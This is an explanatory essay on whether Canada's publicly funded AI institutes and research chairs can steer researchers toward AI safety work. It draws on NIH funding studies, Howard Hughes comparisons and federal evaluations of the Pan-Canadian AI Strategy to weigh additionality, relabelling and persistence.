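# Can publicly funded national AI institutes steer research toward safety?

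## What national AI institutes do and what steering research would mean

A national AI institute is a publicly funded body that hosts or coordinates AI research and training for a country. Canada has three: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Britain has the Alan Turing Institute, while France and Germany divide the work among several university-based centres. Governments mostly wanted these bodies to train specialists, keep leading researchers at home and help companies use AI. Canada's AI funding programme is typical. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists research leadership and a larger pool of experts as first-phase goals. Its closest reference to safety is a line about understanding the effects of advances in AI.

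Since 2023, several of the same governments have also founded AI safety institutes, and Canada now pays researchers at its national institutes to work on safety. Such funding steers research only if it leads researchers to work on different topics than they would have studied without it.

### How an institute works and who pays for it

Mila grew out of a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. Its *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists 197 faculty members, 1,222 student researchers and 725 peer-reviewed articles in about a year. The report also lists 382 projects and engagements to help outside organisations adopt AI, 12 new start-ups and a computing cluster for academic research.

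An institute resembles a large university department, but it borrows professors from many universities instead of belonging to one. The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* lists 57 faculty members, some of whom teach at the University of British Columbia, on the other side of the country. Vector pays scholarships to master's students, but 13 Ontario universities run the degree programmes that it recognises. The institute adds money, computers, colleagues from elsewhere and contact with companies.

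A grant agency, by contrast, reads proposals and pays for research projects in other people's laboratories. In Canada, CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) plays much of this role. It is a non-profit that passes federal money to the three institutes, appoints researchers to funded posts and runs grant competitions.

The institutes have other funders besides the federal government. Vector took in C$36.9 million in the year to March 2025, including C$14.1 million from the federal government, C$8.1 million from Ontario and C$9.1 million from industry partners, according to the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*. Quebec also supports its local institute, Mila, which announced a C$36 million grant from the province. Of Vector's federal income, C$5 million was earmarked for commercialisation, meaning turning research into products. Vector spent C$15.5 million on technology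 adoption and business acceleration, compared with C$12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships. A government that wants more safety work from an institute is therefore one of several funders, and Vector's corporate sponsors, which include Google, Nvidia and Canada's big banks, have their own reasons for funding it.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three are technical bodies inside government with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced systems, and none has the power to regulate. They mainly test models, for instance to find out whether one could help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology.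 They also write guidelines for industry and work with their foreign counterparts. Critics cited by IAPS say that the narrow mandate can neglect fairness and bias, that the institutes may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that closeness to AI companies may compromise their impartiality.

Canada has mixed the two models. A federal department leads the safety institute, and the National Research Council runs projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). CIFAR received C$27 million for a research programme that works closely with Amii, Mila and Vector. A professor can therefore belong to a national AI institute and do research funded by the safety institute.

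The main dates are these:

- 2017: Canada awards CIFAR C$125 million to start what CIFAR (2022) calls the world's first national AI strategy, built around the three institutes.
- 2021: A second phase of the Canadian strategy adds money for commercialisation and technical standards.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Britain and the United States announce their safety institutes.
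- May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, the US commerce secretary launches a network of safety institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a Washington think tank, lists nine countries and the European Union as its initial members.
- November 2024: Canada announces the Canadian AI Safety Institute, nine days before the network's first meeting.
- February 2025: Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, observers took the new name as a sign that it would leave algorithmic bias alone.
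- June 2026: Canada publishes a new strategy, "AI for All". BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* puts the Canadian AI Safety Institute's share at C$50 million, against C$130 million for commercialising research.

### Two kinds of safety research, and why counts of it disagree

Technical safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, and to measure dangerous abilities or failures. For example, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta holds one of the four grants reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Jiang studies failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A service that handles ten million requests a day would still give about ten dangerous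 answers in that time. Jiang proposes to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which would let people compare models on failure rates too small to observe directly.

Sociotechnical safety research studies harms from the use of AI, such as bias, disinformation or false evidence in court. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes a project by Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto on chatbots and political attitudes. Earlier experiments found that one conversation with a chatbot can shift a person's beliefs. Sevi and Mekik will survey a nationally representative sample of voters in several waves and compare people who talk to the same chatbot repeatedly with people who talk to it once. They want to separate the effect of familiarity from that of messages tailored to the person.

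The same CIFAR programme funds both projects and calls both AI safety. The two kinds of research also overlap. A third team, in the same round of grants as Sevi, is using voting theory to seek a technical answer to the social question of how a community could set a language model's behaviour. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) rejects the division, arguing that safety is a property of a whole system, including people, and that separate working groups miss how the parts interact. That is a fair point about how to do the research, but counting it by kind still requires a line somewhere.

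In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining AI safety broadly, so that it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They concede that many in the field use a narrower definition in practice, centred on catastrophes from future systems, and treat bias or privacy as marginal. The choice of definition affects funding because it influences who counts as an expert and which priorities funders hear about.

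Two published counts illustrate how much estimates of the amount of AI safety research can vary. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, uses a broad definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes robustness to unusual inputs, explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes most work on privacy and normative arguments about what fairness means. Using that definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of all AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, uses a narrow definition that puts fairness, truthfulness and reliability in other categories. It counts 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total.

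The narrow definition gives the higher percentage because the two counts divide by different totals. ETO's total is all AI research with English titles and abstracts. The 2026 count covers only papers accepted at three selective machine-learning conferences, over a later period. If an institute moved ten people from drug discovery to bias in hiring software, its safety output would rise under ETO's definition and stay flat under the narrow one. Sevi's experiment would probably be published in a political science journal, which the conference count doesn't cover.

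### Five levers

Flexible funding goes to a person, who then decides what to study. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair gives a researcher several years of federal money, and CIFAR lists drug discovery, self-driving vehicles and materials among the subjects of its chairs. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI talent*, reports 42 appointments and renewals in May 2026. This funding can change what researchers study by letting them take on projects too risky for an ordinary grant panel, but it steers them toward safety only if the funder picks people who are already inclined to work on it.

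In a targeted call, the funder names the topic and researchers write proposals to fit it. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years. The lead applicant had to come from the social sciences or humanities and explain how the project served the Canadian AI Safety Institute's priorities. Potential societal impact counted for 35% of the score, and the applicant's research record for 15%. This gave a historian or economist who had never worked on AI safety a reason to start. The steering was still loose, because the list of topics was two pages of broad questions and applicants could propose others.

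A government can also hire researchers and assign them topics. This is the most direct way to steer research, and it lasts as long as the researchers stay in the job. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Computing power limits which experiments a university group can run. A funder that gives computing time to safety projects makes them cheaper than the alternatives. The British institute offers computing credits along with its grants to allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach". General-purpose clusters such as Mila's let researchers choose from more topics but don't favour any of them.

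Access to unreleased models lets people outside a company study questions they otherwise couldn't, such as whether a system the public can't yet use has a dangerous ability. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* credits safety institutes' governmental status with helping them get access to leading models and giving them leverage over reluctant companies. But the companies own the models, so an institute without regulatory powers needs their consent. A national AI institute made up of professors has even less leverage.

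One researcher often receives several kinds of award. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto holds a chair, leads a technical safety project on groups of AI agents and works on a sociotechnical project with a colleague, Matt Ratto. If Jin's next ten papers are about safety, it will be hard to tell which of the three awards led to that focus, or whether any of them did.

### Three tests

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. Recipients can offer evidence of it. Nicolas Papernot, who studies the security of machine learning, told CIFAR (2025) that Canada would not have adequately supported his long-term research plans without the benefits of his Vector post, which the chairs programme paid for. His claim is specific and he knows his own options, but he was a grant holder speaking to his funder, so it deserves only moderate weight.

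A comparison with what happened elsewhere is better evidence, because safety research was growing anyway. In the narrow conference count, safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of 954 safety papers from 2026, only 150 had a detectable link to any of the safety organisations and funders on the analysts' list. The method misses some links (the analysts guess about a tenth), but most of the growth clearly came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. A government that launched a safety programme in 2024 and saw twice as many safety papers two years later might have seen much the same increase without spending anything.

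Direction is the test of whether research topics changed or only their labels. Researchers know what funders want to read and can easily add a sentence about safety. ETO's rule is useful here because it requires safety to be a paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article does not qualify. Some cases are still arguable. One of the four grants in Jiang's round went to Yonatan Kahn, who will use simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn and how their performance grows with size. This work may well help with safety later, but it could also be described as ordinary learning theory.

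Persistence means that the work continues after the grant ends, either in the researcher's laboratory or in the later jobs of students trained there. The grants to Jiang and Kahn run for one year with a possible second, and Britain's institute has said it is unlikely to repeat its alignment grant programme in 2026. As of December 2026, the Canadian grants from February are still in their first year, so it is too early to know whether their work will persist. The chairs, which date from the 2017 strategy, have a long enough record to judge.

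A grant can pass some of the tests and fail others. In an invented example, Marta Lindqvist is a professor who trains software to find tumours in hospital scans. In 2026 she wins a two-year public grant to study how such software fails when a hospital replaces its scanner, which is safety research by ETO's definition. No other funder wanted the project, and without the grant she would have spent the two years improving accuracy. Her papers are about these failures throughout. The grant passes on additionality and direction. It fails on persistence, because when the money runs out a company offers to pay for accuracy work and she goes back to it.

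Suppose instead that Lindqvist had already decided in 2025 to study failures, after a hospital complained about missed tumours, and that a charity was ready to pay. She takes the public grant instead, writes the same papers and is still on the subject in 2032. Her topic changed and the change lasted, but it would have happened without the public grant, which only replaced the charity's money. An evaluator who only counted her safety papers would rate this second grant above the first.

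## How grants change what scientists study

We can't observe what a scientist with a grant would have studied without it, so economists compare scientists who face different funding offers. The best of these studies come from American medical research, where money changed what established scientists worked on, but even a small change was expensive. The evidence from AI is much more limited.

### The price of a change of topic

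The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, awards grants in two main ways. In its open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything related to health. In a request for applications, the NIH names the subject and sets money aside for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much extra money it takes to get a scientist to change what they study.

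NIH staff told Myers that they write calls largely to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Congress also asks for research on particular subjects, though the resulting calls tend to be broad. After the Zika outbreak of 2016-17, for example, the NIH included its request for a Zika vaccine in a broader call that also covered drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses.

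Myers first needed a measure of the distance between a call and a scientist's earlier papers. The US National Library of Medicine uses an algorithm to find related articles, which scores two documents as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare topics:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x}=\lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{1/f_j}$$

Here $f_j$ is how common topic $j$ is across all documents, and $\lambda_{j,x}$ reflects how often document $x$ mentions it. For the same amount of use, a shared topic that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score. Two papers that both discuss dengue therefore get a much higher score than two that both discuss patients.

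Across about 20 million pairs of scientists and funding calls, the average estimated chance that a scientist would answer a call was only 5.5 in 10,000. Most applicants already worked on similar topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity between a scientist's work and the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

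The effect of money is harder to isolate because a large budget attracts competitors, and expecting more competitors discourages scientists from applying. Myers first predicted how likely each scientist was to apply, based on similarity, the budget and other features of the call. For each scientist, Myers then added up the predictions for everyone else to estimate the expected number of competitors. A second model estimated the effects of money and similarity while holding that number fixed.

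In a version of the model based on papers from the previous five years, a funding call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while a budget one standard deviation larger raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The larger budget therefore makes up for about 0.23 standard deviations of distance. In other versions that use the same units, similarity has between three and six times the weight of money.

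Myers's main estimate is that moving a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an early version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year, which is a lot of money for a small change. Myers illustrates the scale with a team that has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. Three possible next projects, all in virology, span two standard deviations: a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a monkey trial of a vaccine against a relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

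Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can encourage the shift by raising either one. Suppose a scientist has a 20% chance of winning $400,000 a year, close to the average first-year award in Myers's data, for a project near her old work. Her expected funding is $80,000 a year. To draw her one standard deviation further from her old work, a call for proposals would have to raise that to $320,000. The funder could offer $1.6 million a year at the same odds, $800,000 at 40%, or the original $400,000 at 80%. The last option costs no more per grant, but the funder would have to accept four out of five applicants, including some with weak proposals.

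The NIH offered better terms in its targeted calls. Applicants were more likely to win, and first-year awards were about 9% larger than those for open grants in the same research area and year. Among scientists who had received both kinds, the difference was about 22%. If switching topics were effortless, more scientists would have applied to the calls until the advantage disappeared. The remaining advantage roughly measures how hard it is for them to switch, although it could also reflect a dislike of those subjects for other reasons.

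Myers (2024) reports in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, that winners kept working in their new directions and that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. In the estimates with the most controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average journal impact of a scientist's later papers by about 7%. The NIH paid more to get scientists to change direction, but apparently didn't get worse science.

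It is unclear how far these prices apply to AI. Medical laboratories often own single pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning group can use the same computers for a new subject. Funders can also make it easier to change subject by supplying computing time, as Britain's Alignment Project does. Skills, reputation and taste still make it hard for AI researchers to switch. CIFAR's sociotechnical grants of up to C$70,000 a year are far below Myers's million dollars, so they will probably attract mainly people whose work is already close to AI safety. However, social scientists usually work with smaller grants than biologists, and C$70,000 may be a large increase for some of them.

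The NIH calls often funded subjects that scientists had neglected, whereas AI safety was already growing quickly. A call for AI safety research should therefore attract applicants with less money, but more of them would have done the work anyway.

### Long grants with no topic attached

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair has more in common with an investigator appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American non-profit, than with a typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Howard Hughes selects scientists and lets them decide what to study. Around 2010, an appointment lasted five years, the institute typically renewed it at least once, and anyone it dropped received two more years of funding. At the first renewal, reviewers cared more about whether the scientist had started something uncertain than about results. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years,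 paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether the more forgiving terms led scientists to explore more. It opens with Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the money, spent almost all his effort on the third project and later shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques it produced. By his own account, he would have lost his NIH funding if the project had failed.

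Howard Hughes appoints people who are already outstanding, so Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. From these, they selected scientists who resembled the investigators on the recorded traits that matter for appointment, then used statistical weights to make the two groups more similar. They compared how each group's work changed over time, which removes any constant difference in talent. The investigators were appointed between 1993 and 1995, according to Slate.

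Relative to the prize winners, the programme led the investigators to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their keywords were newer and changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work. One would expect more hits and more failures from people taking bigger risks.

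The comparison is still not an experiment, and Howard Hughes may have picked scientists who were about to try something new. Neither the matching nor the before-and-after comparison would fully remove that bias. The appointment also brought resources, prestige, new colleagues and perhaps better students, and the study can only partly separate their effects from those of the funding terms. The extra flops are evidence against prestige as the main explanation, since a famous name should help weak papers too.

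The scientists chose their new topics themselves, which is a drawback for a government that wants safety research. An AI researcher with the same freedom might move into safety, but might also leave language models for drug discovery. A call for proposals sets the subject, but if Myers's results apply to AI, it mostly attracts researchers who already work on similar topics. To draw in researchers from further away, a funder would probably have to offer much better odds of winning a grant, or much more money, than they get elsewhere.

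Canada's chairs have said in surveys what the money did for them, but a comparison between matched groups, as with the prize winners, gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on grant holders guessing what they would have done without the money.

### A targeted call for AI safety

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds university research, opened a targeted call for safety research, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Private philanthropy paid for part of the research. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker whose focus areas include the risks of advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme, and the Good Ventures foundation was also a partner.

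The call asked for ways to build machine-learning systems whose safety people can ensure "with high levels of confidence". NSF specified that this took more than better accuracy, efficiency or scale. Systems had to withstand extreme events and be monitored for unusual and unsafe behaviour. These conditions ruled out projects that only made a model more accurate, but they allowed research on self-driving cars as well as chatbots.

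NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. ExecutiveGov reports that the money went to 11 projects, about $1 million each. One group of recipients is working on distributional reinforcement learning, which trains a system to predict the whole range of results an action might have instead of only the average. This matters for safety because an action with a good average result can still carry a small chance of disaster. Another project guides a system's training with written specifications of what the system must do.

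The NSF has since archived the call, whose last listed deadline was in January 2024, but some of the research continues. GrantEngine, a site that collects grant notices, lists an award of up to $400,000 from the NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy. The award appears to run until July 2027, and its researchers will test their methods on small self-driving cars.

A list of awards can't show what the winners would have studied otherwise. Engineers worked on the safety of automated vehicles long before 2023, and some of them could have met the NSF's conditions without changing their work much. The 2026 count of conference papers has a similar limit, since a paper can be linked to a safety funder even if the funder didn't change its topic.

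A better assessment would compare the winners' later papers with those of applicants who narrowly missed funding. With only 11 projects, the comparison would detect an effect only if it were large. A funder could improve it by choosing by lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally, so that chance alone determined which of them were funded.

Even the NIH, with its far larger budget, has not settled whether targeted calls fund research that would otherwise go unfunded. *Experimentation at NIH* (Myers, 2023) lists this among the questions that experiments could answer. The earlier study showed that winners moved away from their own past work, but another scientist might still have done the same research without a call. In that case, the call changed the winner's topic but added little to the field.

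### Old work in new words

Relabelling means describing existing work in a funder's vocabulary. A researcher who has spent years making image software reliable on blurred photographs might start calling that work AI safety. The description may be accurate, since some definitions of safety include robustness, but the grant hasn't changed what the researcher does.

Ordinary grant rules can encourage something similar. Azoulay and colleagues note that NIH reviewers' demand for preliminary results led many scientists to submit research that was already well developed. In such cases the money supports a topic the scientist had chosen before applying. Capecchi's case shows the opposite problem, in which the funder got different projects from the ones it had approved.

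Myers's data suggest a way to detect relabelling. For each applicant, Myers compared the "distance-needed", from the scientist's earlier papers to the call, with the "distance-traveled", from those papers to the application. The two did not match one for one, and Myers used the relationship between them to adjust the estimates. An evaluator could make the same comparison to look for applicants whose earlier papers were far from the call but whose proposals were very close to those papers. Some would be relabelling old work, while others would be proposing work that a loosely worded call allowed.

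The evaluator would then need to check the papers that followed. If an application looks new but the applicant's later papers closely resemble the earlier ones, the applicant probably changed only the wording. Rejected applicants would again provide a comparison, because researchers change topics even without a grant.

Similarity scores based on words can exaggerate how far an applicant has moved, because the algorithm gives extra weight to rare terms and the applicant may only be repeating a few fashionable phrases. Software can also misclassify words with more than one meaning. When Myers ran the paper's abstract through the National Library of Medicine's indexing program, it filed "elasticity" under the mechanical property of materials. The same problem could arise in AI research, where "alignment" can mean making a model follow human intentions or matching up sentences in two languages.

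A study of AI safety grants should therefore also compare things that are harder to rename, such as datasets, experiments and the work that papers cite. Suppose Lindqvist had won her grant by calling her usual accuracy tests "safety evaluations". Her new papers would use the same scans and report the same measurements as before. Experts who saw only the methods and results, without dates, would struggle to tell which papers came after the grant.

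Funders can also make relabelling harder at the application stage. An August 2025 call (NIH, 2025) bars preliminary data and requires applicants to describe their change in research direction in a separate statement. The ban makes it harder to win money for half-finished work, and evaluators can check later papers against the statement. Applicants can still exaggerate how far they are moving. The NIH brought forward the expiry date of a related call with the same rule from August 2028 to May 2026.

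A rule like this suits a funder that wants to bring new people into AI safety, but it would shut out researchers who already work on safety and need money to continue. An evaluator would have to find out whether those researchers would have left the subject without the grant.

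## Canada's institutes and research chairs and what the evaluations found

Canada began its national AI strategy because its researchers were leaving. American companies started hiring professors and students away from Canadian universities once machine learning had proved useful, as Foteini Agrafioti of the Royal Bank of Canada recalls in The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* University administrators and company executives lobbied for money, and the federal budget of March 2017 gave CIFAR C$125 million to recruit researchers and train students. The federal government has since evaluated the strategy twice, counting chairs, students, papers and partnerships but paying little attention to research topics. The evidence on whether the strategy steered research therefore consists of a few survey answers.

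### Where the money went

Accenture and CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (2020) lists five aims for the first phase: a higher international profile, more productive research, closer collaboration, more AI specialists in Canada, and applications with social and economic benefits. Reducing the risks of AI was not among them. CIFAR did run a small programme called AI & Society, which held workshops on the ethical, legal and economic effects of AI. ISED (2022), the federal innovation ministry, reports that 93% of the money went directly to Amii, Mila and Vector, and CIFAR kept the other 7% for administration, coordination and AI & Society. If that share held for the full C$125 million, CIFAR kept less than C$9 million for all three, compared with a budget of C$86.5 million for the chairs.

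The second phase is worth C$443.8 million between 2021 and 2031. The 2021 budget divided it as follows:

| Recipient | Purpose | C$ million |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | Chairs, research and training in AI | 162.2 |
| Global Innovation Clusters (industry-led groups) | Commercial AI projects | 125 |
| Amii, Mila and Vector | Helping organisations develop, use or sell AI | 60 |
| CIFAR | Its older research programmes, most of them outside AI | 48 |
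| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Computing for AI researchers | 40 |
| Standards Council of Canada | Technical standards | 8.6 |

Commercialisation received C$185 million, or about 42% of the total. The clusters and institutes were to spend that money over five years, an average of C$37 million a year. CIFAR was to spend its money over ten years, an average of C$21 million a year. The Government of Canada added C$174 million to the strategy in late 2024, including another C$24 million for the institutes' commercial work.

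Some advisers on this renewal also stood to benefit from it. The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual report 2020–21* credits the council's advice with a "critical role" in the second phase. Agrafioti co-chaired the council with Yoshua Bengio, then Mila's scientific director.

### Who chooses the research

An institute nominates a researcher for a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, CIFAR approves the nomination, and the chair receives five years of funding. The funding agreements limit spending to graduate students, a supplement to the chair's own salary, administration, and minor hardware and equipment. At one institute, between January 2019 and March 2021, students accounted for 42% of the spending and salary supplements for 40%.

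Chairholders choose their own topics, so the government can influence research mainly through who gets a chair, and the institutes make the first selection. The institutes grew around existing strengths, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in Edmonton and deep learning in Montreal. They will probably nominate people who fit those strengths, which makes a sudden shift to a new subject less likely.

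Chairs also answer to other funders. In ISED's 2022 survey, 43 of 51 chairs also had money from the federal research councils. Interviewees said that the freedom to hold a joint post in industry attracted researchers. Institute researchers wrote 16 papers with company authors in 2017-18 and 276 in 2020-21. The later figure is equivalent to about 31% of the 880 peer-reviewed publications that chairs reported that year, up from 5% in 2017-18. The ministry presents this increase as a success for collaboration but doesn't give the subjects of the joint papers.

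CIFAR also awards small Catalyst grants. In the second phase, the rules required researchers to work with a chair and with another institution but let them choose their subject. Of two recipients the ministry studied, one worked on simulations with many AI agents and on tools for auditing AI, while the other built software to detect gravitational waves.

### The evaluation of the second phase

The fullest account of the strategy is ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). The cover is dated January 2025, but the report covers the period to 31 March 2025, with figures for the 2024-25 financial year, so the ministry must have finished it later. The ministry's own audit and evaluation branch evaluated every part of the strategy except the standards programme.

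The evaluators used five lines of evidence: documents and published literature, the programme's own data, four case studies, five online surveys and 38 interviews. The surveys had these response rates:

| Group surveyed | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 72 of 120 | 60% |
| Leaders of cluster projects | 34 of 61 | 56% |
| Mila's industry partners | 68 of 228 | 30% |
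| Vector's industry partners | 34 of 112 | 30% |
| Amii's industry partners | 67 of 334 | 20% |

Vector surveyed its own partners, and the ministry surveyed the partners of Amii and Mila. The evaluators interviewed six ministry managers, 14 executives or board members of funded organisations, 15 chairs and scientific advisers, and three members of the strategy's national programme committee. All of these interviewees had a part in the strategy, and the evaluators also consulted people involved in it when they picked the case studies. Someone who had been turned down for a chair, or who had left Canada for an American company, might have described the programme differently.

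The evaluators reached 12 findings:

1. The second phase was "foundational" for Canada's competitiveness in AI. Of the chairs surveyed, 84% called it extremely important.
2. Early investment gave Canada a strong base in AI, but federal programmes and AI institutions remain poorly coordinated.
3. The institutes trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year, and companies wanted more training than they could supply.
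4. The project to expand computing power ran one to two years late.
5. The institutes recorded 907 engagements with outside organisations in 2024-25, against a target of 450 for 2026. International work on regulation and responsible AI had become much more important.
6. The number of chairs reached 129 in 2023-24, close to the 2026 target of 135.
7. Stable and flexible funding led to more interdisciplinary research and more publications.
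8. The strategy had effects in sectors such as health care and agriculture, and advanced AI technology, ethics and safety.
9. Companies gained technical skills and developed new products. Of the institutes' industry partners surveyed, 26% reported creating intellectual property.
10. Businesses performed better, and 58% of the institutes' partners reported moderate or significant gains in productivity.
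11. The funded organisations managed their money efficiently, but the people involved wanted stronger central coordination.
12. They also made progress on equity and diversity, and some spent less than planned because projects started late.

The evaluation makes three recommendations. First, the ministry should coordinate the strategy's programmes with one another and with its other AI initiatives. Second, it should clarify how the partners in the computing project reach agreements, and apply the lessons to later projects. Third, it should look for ways to fund CIFAR's international partnerships in areas such as responsible AI.

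Some of the targets were too low to be informative. The second phase aimed for 550 peer-reviewed publications, and the institutes produced between 1,164 and 1,402 a year. The chairs had already reported 880 in 2020-21, before the second phase began. Unless the two evaluations counted very differently, output could have fallen by a third from that level and still met the target. In the first year, the institutes also passed the 2026 target of 150 active research teams.

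### What the chairs said about their own research

Two survey questions come closest to measuring steering. Of the chairs who replied, 65% said that CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research, and 42% said that their research would not have occurred without CIFAR's financial support. About half said that it would have gone ahead without it, but with a different scope, quality or timing.

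The 48 chairs who didn't reply could change both figures considerably. If $N$ chairs received the survey, $n$ replied and a share $p$ of them said yes, the share $P$ for all chairs must lie between two limits:

$$\frac{np}{N}\;\le\;P\;\le\;\frac{np+(N-n)}{N}$$

About 47 of the 72 chairs who responded reported an influence on their research direction. The share for all 120 chairs is therefore between 39% (47/120), if every chair who didn't reply would have said no, and 79% (95/120), if every one would have said yes. About 30 respondents said that their research would not have occurred, which gives a range of 25% to 65%. The ministry reports only percentages, so these calculations assume that all 72 answered both questions.

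The true figures probably lie between these extremes. If the chairs who did not reply were half as likely to say yes as those who did, the shares would be about 52% and 33%. People who value a programme may well be more likely to answer a survey about it, so the reported figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

Even if every chair had responded, their answers could not have established additionality, because they were guessing what they would have done without the money and giving those guesses to the ministry that provides it. The evaluators had no comparison group like the prize winners in Azoulay and colleagues' study.

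The answers are still somewhat informative. In the 2022 survey, only 24% of researchers in CIFAR's older programmes said that their work would not have occurred without CIFAR. Those programmes mostly pay for researchers to meet and collaborate, whereas a chair pays for students and salary, so chairholders would probably depend more on the money. The gap between the two groups suggests that respondents were judging how much the support mattered to them rather than simply praising CIFAR, although the surveys were some years apart.

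"Would not have occurred" could also mean several things. Many chairs had considered posts abroad, and some might have done much the same research there, which would have been a loss to Canada but not to the field. Others might have found a different Canadian funder after a delay. Still others might have dropped the subject altogether, and only in their case would the funding have steered research.

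The 65% figure has a different weakness. The question was about CIFAR's networks and programmes, so a chance conversation at a conference could count as much as five years of funding. The published results also don't show which direction the research took, so a chair who moved from computer vision to drug discovery would be counted the same as one who moved into AI safety.

The ministry could have run a better test with existing records. CIFAR announced its first 29 chairs in 2018, and had 105 by March 2021 and 129 by 2023-24. An evaluator could compare researchers appointed in 2018 with those appointed in 2023, measuring how much the topics of their papers changed in the years when only the first group had chair funding. Counting the safety papers in each group would show whether the change was toward safety. The later group is an imperfect comparison, because institutes may have nominated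 some of these researchers for new work they began in the meantime, but the government would still learn more from this test than from another survey.

### What the evaluators did not measure

A federal evaluation tests a programme against its logic model, a chart that links activities to the results they should produce. The nine outcomes in the second phase's logic model cover commercial projects and investment, research and training, collaboration, companies' skills, the spread of knowledge, the supply of specialists, economic and social benefits, and Canada's international standing. None concerns safety, so the evaluators had no reason to ask how much safety research the strategy produced.

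Safety appears in the evaluation mainly as an example. Interviewees told the evaluators that five years of flexible money let chairs explore new subjects and make "quick pivots (e.g., AI safety)". That is plausible, since a chair can put a new student on a safety problem without asking anyone. But ISED doesn't say how many chairs did so, or what they would have done with an ordinary grant. The eighth finding, that the strategy advanced ethics and safety, rests on the views of interviewees and survey respondents. The supporting figures are about intellectual property, skills, new products, efficiency and jobs.

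The pandemic is a better-documented case of researchers changing topic. ISED's 2022 evaluation reports that nearly a quarter of CIFAR's research community turned to problems raised by COVID-19. Interviewees said the flexible funding helped, but CIFAR also offered special grants for COVID research, and scientists everywhere were turning to the subject. The episode suggests that flexible funding lets researchers respond quickly to an emergency they already care about. It also shows that evaluators can count how many researchers change topic when they look for it.

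The closest thing to a safety target in the second phase was for the institutes to take part in two projects a year on the societal implications of AI, less than one each. In 2022-23 and 2023-24 they had between 14 and 25. That is a real amount of activity, but the target was too low for beating it to show much about the institutes' priorities. They had 360 active research teams in 2023-24, so 25 projects would be a small part of their work even if each had its own team. The ministry doesn't describe the projects. A project on how AI affects wages or on false evidence in court would count toward the target without having to involve technical safety research.

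The companies that worked with the institutes also learned more about building AI than about governing it. In the partner surveys, 64% said they had become better at developing models, compared with 22% for ethics and governance.

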